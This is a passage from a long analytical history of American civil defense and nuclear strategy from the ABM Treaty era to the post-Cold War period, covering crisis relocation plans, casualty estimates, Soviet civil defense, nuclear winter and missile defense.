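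### Brennan's objection

In *For the ABM*, Donald Brennan (1969) argued that both superpowers should build large defenses for their cities instead of adding to their offensive forces. Brennan was a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded after leaving RAND. He considered Safeguard too small, and he disliked that its purpose was to protect the missiles that threatened Russians rather than to protect Americans. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote, as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, Brennan also coined the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction.

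His objection was partly practical, because if deterrence failed, more of the people a government had left exposed would die than had to. He also objected on moral grounds, arguing that a state exists to protect its citizens and shouldn't bargain away their protection to reassure the country that threatens them. Fred Iklé, a strategist who ran the American arms control agency, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1973 that this kind of deterrence relied on "the mass killing of hostages", which people had condemned since the Dark Ages.

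Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, defended the treaty by arguing that neither country could protect its population against missiles, and that trying was wasteful and counterproductive. Wolfgang Panofsky, another physicist and government adviser, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1973 that the mutual hostage relationship resulted from the weapons themselves, not from a chosen policy. On this view, the treaty gave up protection that Americans couldn't have had anyway and got Soviet limits in return.

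This is a good reply about missile defense, because if the Soviets would have responded as McNamara predicted, the treaty deprived the United States of much less protection than Brennan claimed. Brennan's alternative also needed Soviet cooperation, since two large defenses are safer than none only if both countries stop building missiles to get through them. But the reply doesn't apply to fallout shelters, which the treaty allowed and which the Pentagon's 1964 study had expected to save 40 million people or more. Brennan's complaint about leaving people exposed by design fits the shelter budget better than the treaty.

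### Limited nuclear options

Nixon also doubted assured destruction. In 1970 he asked Congress whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass killing of Soviet civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow. James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, tried to give the president less destructive options. In his 1974 targeting directive, which is included in Burr's documentary history, he told commanders to prepare attacks ranging from limited strikes to major ones.

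A president might, for example, destroy a few Soviet airfields and then offer to stop. If the Soviets accepted, most people on both sides would live. This limits damage through restraint, as McNamara's "no cities" doctrine had tried to do. Both plans work only if the Soviets recognize that the attack is limited, still have a working government to decide on a reply, and prefer stopping to hitting back harder.

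It was also hard to predict how many people a limited attack would kill. In September 1974 Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos might kill about 800,000 people, mainly through fallout. Senators asked for a review. When the Pentagon repeated the calculation with larger weapons, explosions on the ground and fewer people in good shelter, its highest estimates were around 20 million deaths. The range made the strategy look less safe, but it made civil defense look more useful, because most of the people at risk would be far enough from the silos for shelter to save them.

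### Crisis relocation

In February 1975 Schlesinger announced plans for evacuating American cities in a crisis. According to Blanchard, he wanted the United States to be able to respond in kind if the Soviets tried to intimidate it by evacuating their own cities, a tactic Kahn had worried about in 1960. He also wanted to be able to reduce deaths if an attack seemed imminent. By 1977 planners were at work in nearly every state.

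Crisis relocation depended on several days of warning. Planners assumed that a nuclear war would follow a period of rising tension, during which the president would tell people to leave the likely targets. These "risk areas" were the areas around missile fields and bomber and submarine bases, along with most cities of more than 50,000 people. About two thirds of Americans lived in them.

Families would drive to a rural "host area" that planners had assigned to their neighborhood, while buses and trains carried people without cars. The evacuation would take about three days. Local officials would house the newcomers in schools, churches and offices, and food distributors would redirect their trucks from the cities to the host areas. Essential workers, such as power plant crews, would live close enough to commute back into the risk area.

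Evacuation would take people away from the blast but not the fallout, and small towns had far too few basements, so evacuees and their hosts would have to pile earth against walls and onto roofs, or dig trenches and cover them. Cresson Kearny, an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, published instructions in *Nuclear War Survival Skills* (1979). About 3.6 inches of packed earth stops half of the gamma radiation, so two feet reduces it about a hundredfold, well beyond the fortyfold reduction that the 1960s standard required. In his tests, families with no training generally finished a shelter within two days.

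The evacuation would take five days, three of driving and two of digging, and an attack on the second day would catch millions of people on the road. Blanchard points out that the planners never defined how intense a crisis had to be before the evacuation began, and that a crisis might escalate before leaders understood how serious it was. A president would also have good reasons to wait, because evacuating would shut down much of the economy and the Soviets might take it as preparation for a first strike. A group of citizens had warned Johnson in 1966 that in a fast-moving crisis even simple shelter preparations "might well be too provocative or too alarming" to order.

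Suppose a crisis has a 10 percent chance of ending in war, and a completed evacuation would cut the deaths in that war from 100 million to 40 million. Evacuating would reduce expected deaths unless it raised the chance of war above 25 percent, two and a half times the original risk. But if the Soviets responded by attacking while people were still on the road, the evacuation might not reduce deaths at all, so it would not make up for any added risk of such an attack.

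### The 80 percent figure

The most quoted estimate of what relocation could achieve came from a scenario called CRP-2B, in which 1,444 Soviet weapons with a combined yield of 6,559 megatons explode on the United States. The scenario probably dates from 1976. *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack*, published that June by Carsten Haaland, Conrad Chester and Eugene Wigner of Oak Ridge, used an attack of exactly 6,559 megatons. The scenario most likely came from the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, the Pentagon agency that, according to Yoshpe, ran civil defense from 1972 to 1979. Some accounts credit FEMA, which didn't exist until 1979 and probably inherited it.

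In the 1980s members of Congress and other officials cited CRP-2B as a study that had found an 80 percent survival rate. But the designers of the computer model had assumed from the start that 80 percent of the people in the target areas would leave and survive. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke quotes a correction by Charles Estes, a Pentagon official, who called the figure "an entering assumption" and not a finding. The model's assumptions about survival came from a survey of the opinions of civil defense managers, academics and contractors, many of whom had an interest in the program.

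If 80 percent of the 218 million Americans of the time survived, about 44 million would die. Projections for the same attack put deaths at 85 million to 125 million, or 39 to 57 percent of the population. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, took the loss of hospitals into account and estimated in 1986 that only 60 million people would survive. He expected one hospital bed for every 563 severely injured people.

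The more careful Oak Ridge study assumed that evacuees had reached adequate fallout shelters and examined whether they could stay alive afterwards. It found that the country would have enough grain, and enough fuel to move it, but that some areas would face mass starvation unless large shipments began within two or three weeks. The finding about food is useful, but it can't show how many people would have reached the shelters.

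### How good was Soviet civil defense?

American interest in relocation grew partly because several analysts believed the Soviets could do it well. Leon Goure, who had studied Soviet civil defense since his time at RAND, argued in *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976) that the Soviet government took its program seriously. He cited Soviet claims that evacuation and shelters would cut losses in the cities from 80 or 90 percent of the population to between 5 and 8 percent. T. K. Jones, an analyst at Boeing, told Congress in 1976 that the Soviets could hold their deaths to a few percent of the population. He had also tested ways of packing earth around factory machines to protect them from nearby explosions.

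Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, asked how many deaths Soviet leaders would accept. In "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" (*Commentary*, July 1977), he noted that the country had lost 20 million of its 170 million people in the Second World War and could now lose 30 million and be no worse off in proportion. Wohlstetter and Rowen had made a similar comparison in 1959, but used it to argue for a larger and more reliable American deterrent.

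In its July 1978 assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, the CIA agreed that the program was substantial, with more than 100,000 full-time staff, blast shelters for most leaders, and shelter space for at least 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. Most people in the cities would therefore have to rely on evacuation, and the results would depend on how long the Soviets had to prepare.

| Time to prepare | Soviet casualties, including injured |
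|---|---|
| A few hours or less | well over 100 million |
| Two or three days | less than half as many |
| A week or more | low tens of millions |

The last row is close to Pipes's 30 million, so the two sides disagreed less about the arithmetic than about what Soviet leaders would conclude from it. The CIA doubted that those leaders could be confident of having the week to evacuate, or of the evacuation working, and concluded that civil defense would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear war. Americans would also notice the evacuation and could send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert. Fred Kaplan, a defense writer, objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1978 that Goure relied on manuals describing what was supposed to happen. There was no evidence that the Soviets had ever practiced evacuating a large city.

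In a study that December, the American arms control agency estimated that evacuation could hold Soviet deaths to between 23 and 34 million if the United States kept aiming at its usual targets, but that between 54 and 65 million would die if it aimed at the evacuees instead. A Soviet leader would therefore need not only a well-organized evacuation but also American willingness to avoid targeting the evacuees.

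The critics have the stronger argument, because a leader would have to be very confident to start a war relying on a week-long evacuation that nobody had rehearsed. But their argument also weakens the case for American crisis relocation, which had the same problems and much less funding. People who thought Soviet civil defense was undermining American deterrence also had little reason to assume that Soviet leaders would see a comparable American program as harmless.

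### Carter's directives

President Carter ordered studies of civil defense soon after taking office, and in September 1978 he approved Presidential Directive 41. Under the directive, civil defense was meant to help more Americans survive a war, strengthen deterrence and stability, and make it harder for the Soviets to coerce the United States in a crisis. The directive also included relocation planning. Linking civil defense to deterrence was a large change in the official argument, because Kennedy had specifically denied that shelters could deter anyone.

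The directive had very little effect on the budget. Blanchard reports that the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, recommended a seven-year program of improvements. Carter asked for almost no real growth, and the appropriation for fiscal 1980 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The CIA had estimated that matching the Soviet program would cost about $3 billion a year. A program this small seems unlikely to have impressed the Soviets, even with the directive behind it.

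In July 1980, Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for more flexible nuclear war plans and put more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces, leaders and command posts. Brown presented it as a way of persuading Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war of any size. The directive therefore revived counterforce mainly for deterrence, and the government had no serious program for protecting Americans if deterrence failed. The flexibility was also partly theoretical. Burr writes that the officers in Nebraska who prepared the actual war plan worked without reference to Carter's guidance on limited options and sparing cities, and that Pentagon civilians gained some control over them only in the mid-1980s.

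### The 1979 estimates by type of attack

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published *The Effects of Nuclear War* in May 1979. The report described four kinds of attack and covered both American and Soviet victims.

| Type of attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One large city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | 1 to 5 million |
| Counterforce, from missile silos alone to other nuclear bases as well | 1 to 20 million |
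| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 20 to 160 million |

The ranges are wide because the results depend on the size of the weapons, the height of the explosions, the weather, and how many people have shelter or have left the cities. Supporters of limited options could point out that the highest estimate of deaths from a counterforce attack was no greater than the lowest estimate for a general attack. Opponents could reply that an attack that killed 20 million people could hardly be called limited, and that nothing guaranteed the war would stop there.

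The analysts thought the effects that nobody could calculate were "at least as important as those for which calculations are attempted". After a general attack, survivors would live on existing stocks of food and fuel while they tried to restart production. If the stocks ran out first, production would fall further and more people would die. The analysts warned that tens of millions more might die this way even if the immediate deaths were near the bottom of the estimated range. Kahn had made recovery depend on survivors getting through the first months and making basic repairs, and twenty years later nobody had found a way to calculate whether they would.

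### Gray and Payne against Jervis

Colin Gray and Keith Payne, two strategists at the Hudson Institute, made the fullest case for damage limitation in "Victory Is Possible" (*Foreign Policy*, Summer 1980). The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Europe. Gray and Payne argued that no president could credibly make that threat, or should carry it out, if 100 million or more Americans were likely to die as a result. They blamed assured destruction for this problem, and for leaving the country with no idea of what to do if deterrence failed.

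They wanted the United States to plan for victory, which meant destroying the Soviet state's ability to control its territory while keeping American losses low enough for the country to recover. American missiles would attack Soviet weapons, leaders and security police. Missile defense, air defense and civil defense would then limit the damage from the remaining retaliation. They thought these programs together should hold American deaths to about 20 million.

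This is Kahn's argument about Type II deterrence, and 20 million is close to the loss he had thought a president might accept for Europe. But Gray and Payne did not publish a calculation to support the number. Keeping losses that low would require a missile defense that the treaty prohibited, a civil defense program that Congress had refused to fund for almost twenty years, and an attack that destroyed most Soviet weapons before they could be launched. The strategy would also give Soviet leaders, who would be among the first targets, a strong reason to fire early.

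Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, denied that a lead in weapons could provide this kind of safety. In "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (*Political Science Quarterly*, Winter 1979–80), he argued that once both countries can destroy each other's cities after absorbing an attack, extra warheads protect neither. The side that is ahead still loses its cities if the war continues. The outcome of a crisis therefore depends on which government is more willing to risk a disaster that neither can control, which has more to do with how much each cares about the dispute than with who would have more missiles left. He later wrote that mutual assured destruction is a fact, whatever policy a government adopts.

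Jervis also argued against limited options, because a country whose cities are exposed can keep a war limited only if its enemy cooperates. An advantage in counterforce weapons therefore doesn't let it win on its own terms. Gray and Payne could reply that if vulnerability makes the American threat over Europe hard to believe, calling vulnerability a fact doesn't help the Europeans. Jervis thought the threat still worked well enough, because even a small chance of nuclear war would deter an attack on Europe. The Soviets only had to believe that a war there might get out of hand, not that an American president would deliberately choose to lose 100 million people.

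Jervis has the stronger case about what the superpowers could achieve, because damage limitation on Gray and Payne's scale needed everything to work the first time against an opponent determined to prevent it. But his argument doesn't answer Kahn's older point that 40 million deaths are fewer than 80 million. It is a reason not to expect a president to fight more boldly because of civil defense, but a much weaker reason not to have any civil defense in case a war happens anyway.

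## Reagan's civil defense plan, nuclear winter and missile defense, 1981 to 1991

Carter's directive on civil defense had set goals without a deadline or much money. Ronald Reagan kept the goals and tried to add a deadline and more funding. In October 1981 he promised to improve civil defense as part of his buildup of nuclear forces, and early the next year he signed a directive that called for working plans to protect the population by the end of 1989. FEMA estimated the cost at $4.2 billion over seven years.

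### The $4.2 billion plan

FEMA explained the plan in a March 1982 paper, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982). The program was supposed to save lives in an attack, make an attack less likely, and help states deal with peacetime disasters. Crisis relocation, which covered about 145 million people, would save most of the lives. FEMA expected 40 percent of Americans to survive a large attack with existing preparations. With the new program and several days of warning, it expected up to twice as many to survive.

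The higher figure, 80 percent, deserves little trust because it matches one that the designers of the CRP-2B scenario had assumed rather than calculated. But the plan was cheap enough to consider even if FEMA was badly wrong. In a population of about 230 million, doubling the number of survivors would save 92 million people, at a cost of about $46 each if the war happens. If FEMA was ten times too optimistic, the cost rises to $460 each. The first year's request of $252 million came to $1.10 per American. Time's *Dig a Hole* compared it with the $257 million that Kennedy's administration spent after the Berlin crisis, equivalent to $920 million in 1982.

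The $4.2 billion left out some expensive parts of the plan, including blast shelters for the roughly 4 million essential workers FEMA wanted to keep working in the evacuated areas. Those shelters would cost another $3.6 to $6 billion, according to GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), an audit for Congress.

### Matching the Soviets

Supporters in Congress worried about the Soviet program as well as the American death toll. Representative Donald Mitchell of New York told the House in October 1981 that if Soviet weapons would do far more damage to Americans than American weapons would to the Soviets, "it is as though they had far more weapons".

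The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) developed this argument. If Soviet leaders could hold their losses to a level they considered acceptable and Americans couldn't, the Soviets might expect an American president to give way in a crisis, or even not to retaliate after a first strike. Similar protection on both sides would remove that advantage, so American civil defense would make war less likely (in the earlier notation, *x* would be negative).

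This argument depends on Soviet leaders trusting their own civil defense, but the CIA had concluded in 1978 that it would not lead them to take greater risks.

Heritage responded to the worry that Soviet leaders would see an American program as a threat by arguing that civil defense endangers only their ability to retaliate against American civilians. But the Soviets relied on that ability to deter an American attack. The Center for Defense Information, a research group run by retired officers, opposed the plan. Its *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) noted that the administration described relocation as a response to a Soviet evacuation, although the United States might evacuate first in a real crisis. The Center thought an evacuation by either side could trigger the war.

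### What Congress provided

In July 1982 the House voted 240 to 163 to keep the program in a defense bill, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *House OKs start-up funds for big civil defense plan* (1982). That bill only authorized the spending, and the appropriations committees still had to provide the money. By Heritage's figures, Congress gave civil defense $148 million of the $252 million planned for fiscal 1983, $169 million of $310 million for 1984, and $190 million of $355 million for 1985. Reagan's plan also put $2.4 billion, more than half the total, in its last two years, so a later Congress would have had to decide on most of the spending even if the early years had been fully funded.

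In an explanation quoted by Blanchard, the House Appropriations Committee said it wanted a larger civil defense effort but did not believe that crisis relocation would work. It had good reasons for doubt, but the cuts also fell on measures that would have helped people who stayed at home. In 1983 Congress provided nothing for marking and stocking shelters, ventilation kits, or printing survival instructions in telephone books. Still, the House wasn't willing to abolish the program, and in May 1984 it voted 301 to 87 against a proposal to bar FEMA from spending anything on preparing for nuclear war.

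### The doctors' campaign

The best-known opponents were doctors. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group founded in 1961 and revived in the late 1970s, held public meetings at which doctors described what a nuclear explosion would do to the local hospitals. In 1962, three of its founders had estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that an attack would leave Boston with one working doctor for about every 1,700 injured people. If each doctor spent ten minutes on each patient and worked 20 hours a day, it would take two weeks to see everyone once.

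The Harvard Crimson's *War Aftermath Described* (1981) reported the radiologist Herbert Abrams's conclusion that infection and communicable disease would be the main medical problem for people who survived the first weeks after a nuclear war. Radiation weakens the immune system, and survivors would be living in crowded shelters with poor sanitation and few antibiotics. In April 1982 the American College of Physicians (1982) declared that "there can be no adequate medical preparedness" for nuclear war. An international group founded by American and Soviet doctors won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

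The campaigners concluded that since they could not treat the victims, medicine could help only by preventing the war. They were almost certainly right about treatment, but fallout shelters keep people from needing a doctor. If a basement reduces someone's dose from 800 roentgens to 80, the overwhelmed hospital has one fewer patient. The collapse of medical care therefore makes it more valuable to prevent injuries, as long as people can also find food and clean water afterwards.

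The doctors had a better argument about how leaders behave. They worried that officials who expected most people to survive a nuclear war would be less careful to avoid one, which is the moral hazard problem that Kennedy had passed over. Some officials gave them good reason to worry. T. K. Jones, the former Boeing analyst, now held a senior post at the Pentagon and had told a reporter, "Everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around". He meant that people could dig a hole, lay doors across it and cover the doors with three feet of dirt. This is decent advice for people far from any target, but it was alarming that an official responsible for nuclear forces said it would save everybody.

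### Cities that refused to plan

*The Counterfeit Ark* (Leaning and Keyes, 1984), a book sponsored by Physicians for Social Responsibility, collected the case against crisis relocation. Critics said the plan offered false safety because it depended on a long warning, calm drivers, willing hosts, and supplies that nobody had bought. The Center for Defense Information estimated that sheltering 10,000 people under FEMA's do-it-yourself designs could take 300,000 to 500,000 logs. It also expected host towns to run short of supplies if the attack didn't come for several weeks.

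By June 1982, 39 local governments had rejected the relocation plans, including New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston. Cambridge, Massachusetts, sent its residents a booklet that described the effects of nuclear weapons and urged them to work to prevent nuclear war instead.

The program had other problems besides refusals. GAO found that planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans by the end of fiscal 1983, but for only 5 of the 30 most populous target areas, where 84 million people lived. The states had started with the small, easy areas, and FEMA had told them to give priority to places near missile fields and bomber bases. Virginia had assigned counties to receive people from Washington and Maryland with almost no coordination between the three governments. The auditors visited 11 radio stations that FEMA counted as fully protected against an attack, and all 11 had defects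 that might keep them off the air.

The local governments had a right to object to a federal policy they thought dangerous, but refusing to plan would not have kept their residents at home. FEMA expected many people to leave on their own in a severe crisis, whatever officials told them. A city without a plan would still have had traffic jams, but no arrangements for housing the people who left. The refusals make more sense as an attempt to change national policy than as a way to protect New Yorkers.

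### Partial protection

Civil defense officials answered that their critics were judging the program against perfect safety. Blanchard writes that every government study published between 1945 and 1974 found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. He blames politics rather than technology for the weak American program. Sincere (1984), reviewing *The Counterfeit Ark* for the *New York Tribune*, called relocation sound because the best protection from a nuclear weapon is to be far away when it explodes.

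Reason magazine's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982) attacked the claim that nobody would survive a nuclear war. It singled out Helen Caldicott, a leader of the doctors' campaign, and Jonathan Schell, whose bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* warned of human extinction. It argued that such warnings discouraged precautions that would protect many people. It was right that many Americans would survive the blast, heat and fallout of a Soviet attack, as even pessimistic government estimates had shown.

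These replies are much stronger for fallout shelters than for relocation. FEMA considered a surprise attack very unlikely because the Soviets would first have to evacuate their own cities, which would take about a week and give Americans time to do the same. That may be true of a war that Soviet leaders planned in advance, but a war could also start with a false alarm or a crisis that got out of control in a few hours, before either side had evacuated. Relocation would therefore protect people least in the accidental wars that Kennedy had wanted to insure against, and best in a deliberate war, which deterrence was already supposed to prevent.

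### How smoke could cool the Earth

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science*, known by their initials as TTAPS, that calculated how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. Most civil defense estimates had left this effect out. Turco named it "nuclear winter". Paul Crutzen and John Birks had suggested the problem the year before, mainly with forest fires in mind.

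Burning oil, plastic and asphalt produce very black soot. If fires carry the soot high enough, it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground, while the ground goes on losing heat to space. The land therefore cools, as it does at night, but for weeks. Scientists measure the thickness of such a layer by its optical depth, *τ*. With the sun directly overhead, the fraction of direct sunlight that gets through is

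e^(−*τ*)

so an optical depth of 2 lets through about 14 percent and an optical depth of 4 lets through about 2 percent. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is very little rain higher up, so the height of the smoke matters almost as much as the amount.

The TTAPS team modeled dozens of cases. In the main one, a 5,000-megaton war with about a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry produced roughly 225 million tons of smoke. Average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell from 13°C to about −23°C within a few weeks and stayed below freezing for months. In another case, a thousand 100-kiloton weapons, only 100 megatons in total, hit city centers and produced about 150 million tons of smoke and nearly as much cooling. A much larger attack on missile silos alone raised a lot of dust but little smoke, and it cooled the land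 much less.

The model was very simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no oceans, seasons or winds. The paper acknowledged that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts. Some scientists complained that Sagan had announced the results in a Sunday newspaper magazine almost two months before the paper came out.

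### Later estimates

Nobody could be sure how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. The estimate is the area burned multiplied by the fuel per acre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot produced per ton burned and the share of the soot that escapes the first rain. If each of these five numbers is 50 percent too high, the estimate is almost eight times the true figure. In 1985 a National Research Council committee chose 180 million tons as its central estimate for a major war but considered anything from 20 million to 650 million plausible.

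Better climate models mostly lowered estimates of the cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model with oceans, winds and rain. In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (*Foreign Affairs*, Summer 1986), they estimated that a summer war would lower land temperatures by roughly 10 to 15 degrees, and that temperatures would recover much sooner than earlier estimates had suggested. A winter war would have less effect, because there would be less sunlight for the smoke to block. They thought the chance of a global apocalypse was vanishingly small.

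However, researchers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, found that sunlight would heat the sooty air and make it rise, in some cases above the rain, so part of the smoke would last much longer than the first models had predicted. When the TTAPS team reviewed the research in *Science* in January 1990, it expected average summer cooling of about 10 to 20 degrees across the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, with deeper local drops. This was much less cooling than in the original result, but still enough to ruin a harvest.

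A drop of a few degrees at the wrong time may stop rice from forming grain, so people could starve even if summer temperatures stayed above freezing. In a two-volume study published in 1985 and 1986, SCOPE, an international committee of scientists, also considered the loss of trade in food, fuel and fertilizer. It concluded that hunger in countries that no weapon had hit could kill more people than the explosions.

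### What nuclear winter did to the case for shelters

Kahn had explicitly assumed that the effects he left out would not matter. If the nuclear winter theory was even partly right, those effects might matter more than everything he had included.

Suppose a war would directly kill 100 million Americans, and shelters would save 40 million of them. Counting only those deaths, *r* is 0.4, and the shelters are worth having unless they raise the probability of war by more than two-thirds. Now suppose the smoke would also cause a famine that kills a billion people in other countries. The shelters still save 40 million lives, but the total loss is 1.1 billion, so *r* falls below 0.04. The shelters then do more harm than good if they raise the probability of war by as little as 4 percent. The billion is an invented number, but the estimates of the 1980s did not rule it out.

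Americans could face a similar problem at home. If the surviving food could feed 80 million people for a year, sheltering more people than that from fallout would not increase the number who lived through the year. Stored food would then save more lives than additional shelter space. The 1976 Oak Ridge study had found that the country had enough grain if trucks and trains could move it, but it did not consider the loss of a whole summer's crops. Large grain stocks might still have prevented mass starvation in the United States, but no American civil defense plan would have fed people in India.

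Sagan argued differently in *Foreign Affairs* that a successful first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation if its smoke ruined the attacker's own harvest. He wanted both arsenals cut below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the research supported its existing policy of deterrence and missile defense. Heritage dismissed the theory in a footnote as probably wrong and objected to using it as a reason to give up civil defense. That objection is fair for direct American deaths, since uncertain climate effects are no reason to let people die of fallout. But a risk to a billion people should still count, even if its probability is fairly low.

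### Missile defense and Nitze's test

Reagan wanted to end mutual vulnerability. On March 23, 1983, he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and small interceptor missiles, many of them to be based in space.

In a February 1985 speech, Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator who had helped write the Gaither report, set out two conditions for deploying such a defense. It had to be able to survive a direct attack, because otherwise it would invite one. Adding more defenses also had to cost less than the weapons the other side would need to add to overcome them. Reagan adopted both conditions as policy that spring.

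The second condition was that the marginal cost-exchange ratio from the 1964 study be below 1, which would give the Soviets a reason to stop building missiles and negotiate. If the ratio was above 1, McNamara's old objection still applied.

Defenses in space had trouble with both conditions. A satellite in low orbit would pass over the Soviet missile fields for only a small part of each day. If one in ten were in range at any moment, the United States would have to add about ten interceptors to have one more overhead for each missile the Soviets added to the same field. Each interceptor, including its share of the satellite and the launch, would have to cost less than a tenth as much as the missile. The satellites would also follow predictable paths, so the Soviets could shoot them down or station explosives nearby. Garwin, the physicist who had defended the ABM Treaty, and several colleagues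 raised objections like these in *Scientific American* in 1984.

Supporters answered that new technology could change the costs, and that even an imperfect defense would make a first strike harder to plan. Critics had pointed out that if 5 percent of 5,000 Soviet warheads got through, those 250 could kill tens of millions of people. Heritage replied that this was true only if the United States neglected civil defense, since many of the 250 would hit military targets and shelters would save people from the rest. This argument matches the 1964 study's finding that missile defense works poorly without fallout shelters.

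A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 1987 that lasers and particle beams had to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense, and that an informed decision would take at least a decade of research. Later designs relied on interceptors and aimed to disrupt a Soviet first strike rather than protect every city. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal again, to stopping an accidental or limited attack of up to about 200 warheads. By then SDI had cost about $20 billion, and nobody had shown that a large defense could meet Nitze's conditions.

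### From nuclear attack to all hazards

The administration's enthusiasm for missile defense did not help civil defense. After Congress cut funding for the first year of the seven-year plan, FEMA rewrote its fiscal 1984 request around preparations that are useful in many kinds of emergency. Floods, chemical spills and nuclear attacks all require warning, communications, evacuation and shelter. State planners who had worked on crisis relocation would help towns prepare for the emergencies they were likely to face. Engineers would look for buildings that could protect people from hurricanes and tornadoes as well as fallout.

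Congress had made this easier in December 1981 by explicitly allowing civil defense money to be spent on peacetime disasters, as long as this did not weaken preparations for an attack. But according to Blanchard, two House subcommittee chairmen suspected that FEMA had kept the relocation plan and only changed the wording, while the Senate Armed Services Committee warned the agency not to neglect nuclear attack.

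FEMA soon abandoned the seven-year plan. In the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?*, a former ally complained that the administration was ending the expansion of civil defense while promoting SDI, even though Reagan valued defense more than his predecessors had.

The shift made practical sense because a siren that warns of tornadoes is useful even if there is never a nuclear war, and local officials were more likely to maintain it. But peacetime disasters don't usually require people to spend two weeks in a basement, so a program that has to be useful every year tends to neglect shelter supplies and radiation meters, as had already happened under Nixon.

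### The treaties that ended the buildup

Arms control succeeded where missile defense and civil defense had failed, though mostly because Soviet policy changed. At their summit in Iceland in October 1986, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories and Reagan refused. Soviet scientists had advised their government that it could counter a space defense for much less than the defense would cost. Early in 1987, Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI for an agreement on missiles in Europe.

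The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 under mutual inspection. These included the American Pershing II, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The treaty therefore gave both sides more time to check a warning before responding.

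The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each country could actually have more warheads than that, because the treaty could count many weapons on a bomber as one warhead.

Cuts like these can make war less likely as well as less deadly, whereas shelters only reduce deaths. But 6,000 warheads on each side was still six times as many as in the TTAPS team's small attack on cities. The better relations that made the treaties possible probably reduced the danger more than the cuts did. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

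### What the country spent

The Center for Defense Information put American spending on civil defense from 1950 to 1982 at $2.6 billion. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programs from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars.

The $2.6 billion is a sum of budgets from different years, not adjusted for inflation. Multiplying it by five adjusts generously, and adding roughly $2 billion for the 1983 to 1991 budgets brings civil defense to about $15 billion, or less than 0.3 percent of the nuclear total. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover slightly different years and the nuclear total includes the cost of cleaning up nuclear waste, but no reasonable correction would make civil defense a large share.

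Spending only a small share on civil defense wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the retaliatory force may have prevented a war that no shelter program could have made tolerable. But the United States could have afforded both. The fallout shelters for everyone that Kent's team priced at $5.2 billion in 1964 would have cost about $26 billion in 1996 dollars, less than half of one percent of what the country spent on nuclear weapons.

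## Damage limitation and shelters since 1991

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals much further than START had required, and public interest in surviving a nuclear war faded. Arms controllers mostly welcomed the cuts, but a few strategists noticed that smaller arsenals also left fewer targets for a first strike.

### Better aim

In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American surprise attack on Russia. During the Cold War, analysts had used the same kind of model to show that no such attack could succeed, but the new results suggested that one might destroy the whole Russian arsenal. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) describe Russia as the hardest case for their claim, since every other arsenal was smaller.

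Most of the change came from better accuracy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, an average of about 166 silos would survive the 1985 warheads, and two would survive the 2017 warheads. But if the 2017 warheads fail independently, there is still an 87 percent chance that at least one silo survives, which is too high for an attacker who can't accept the loss of a city.

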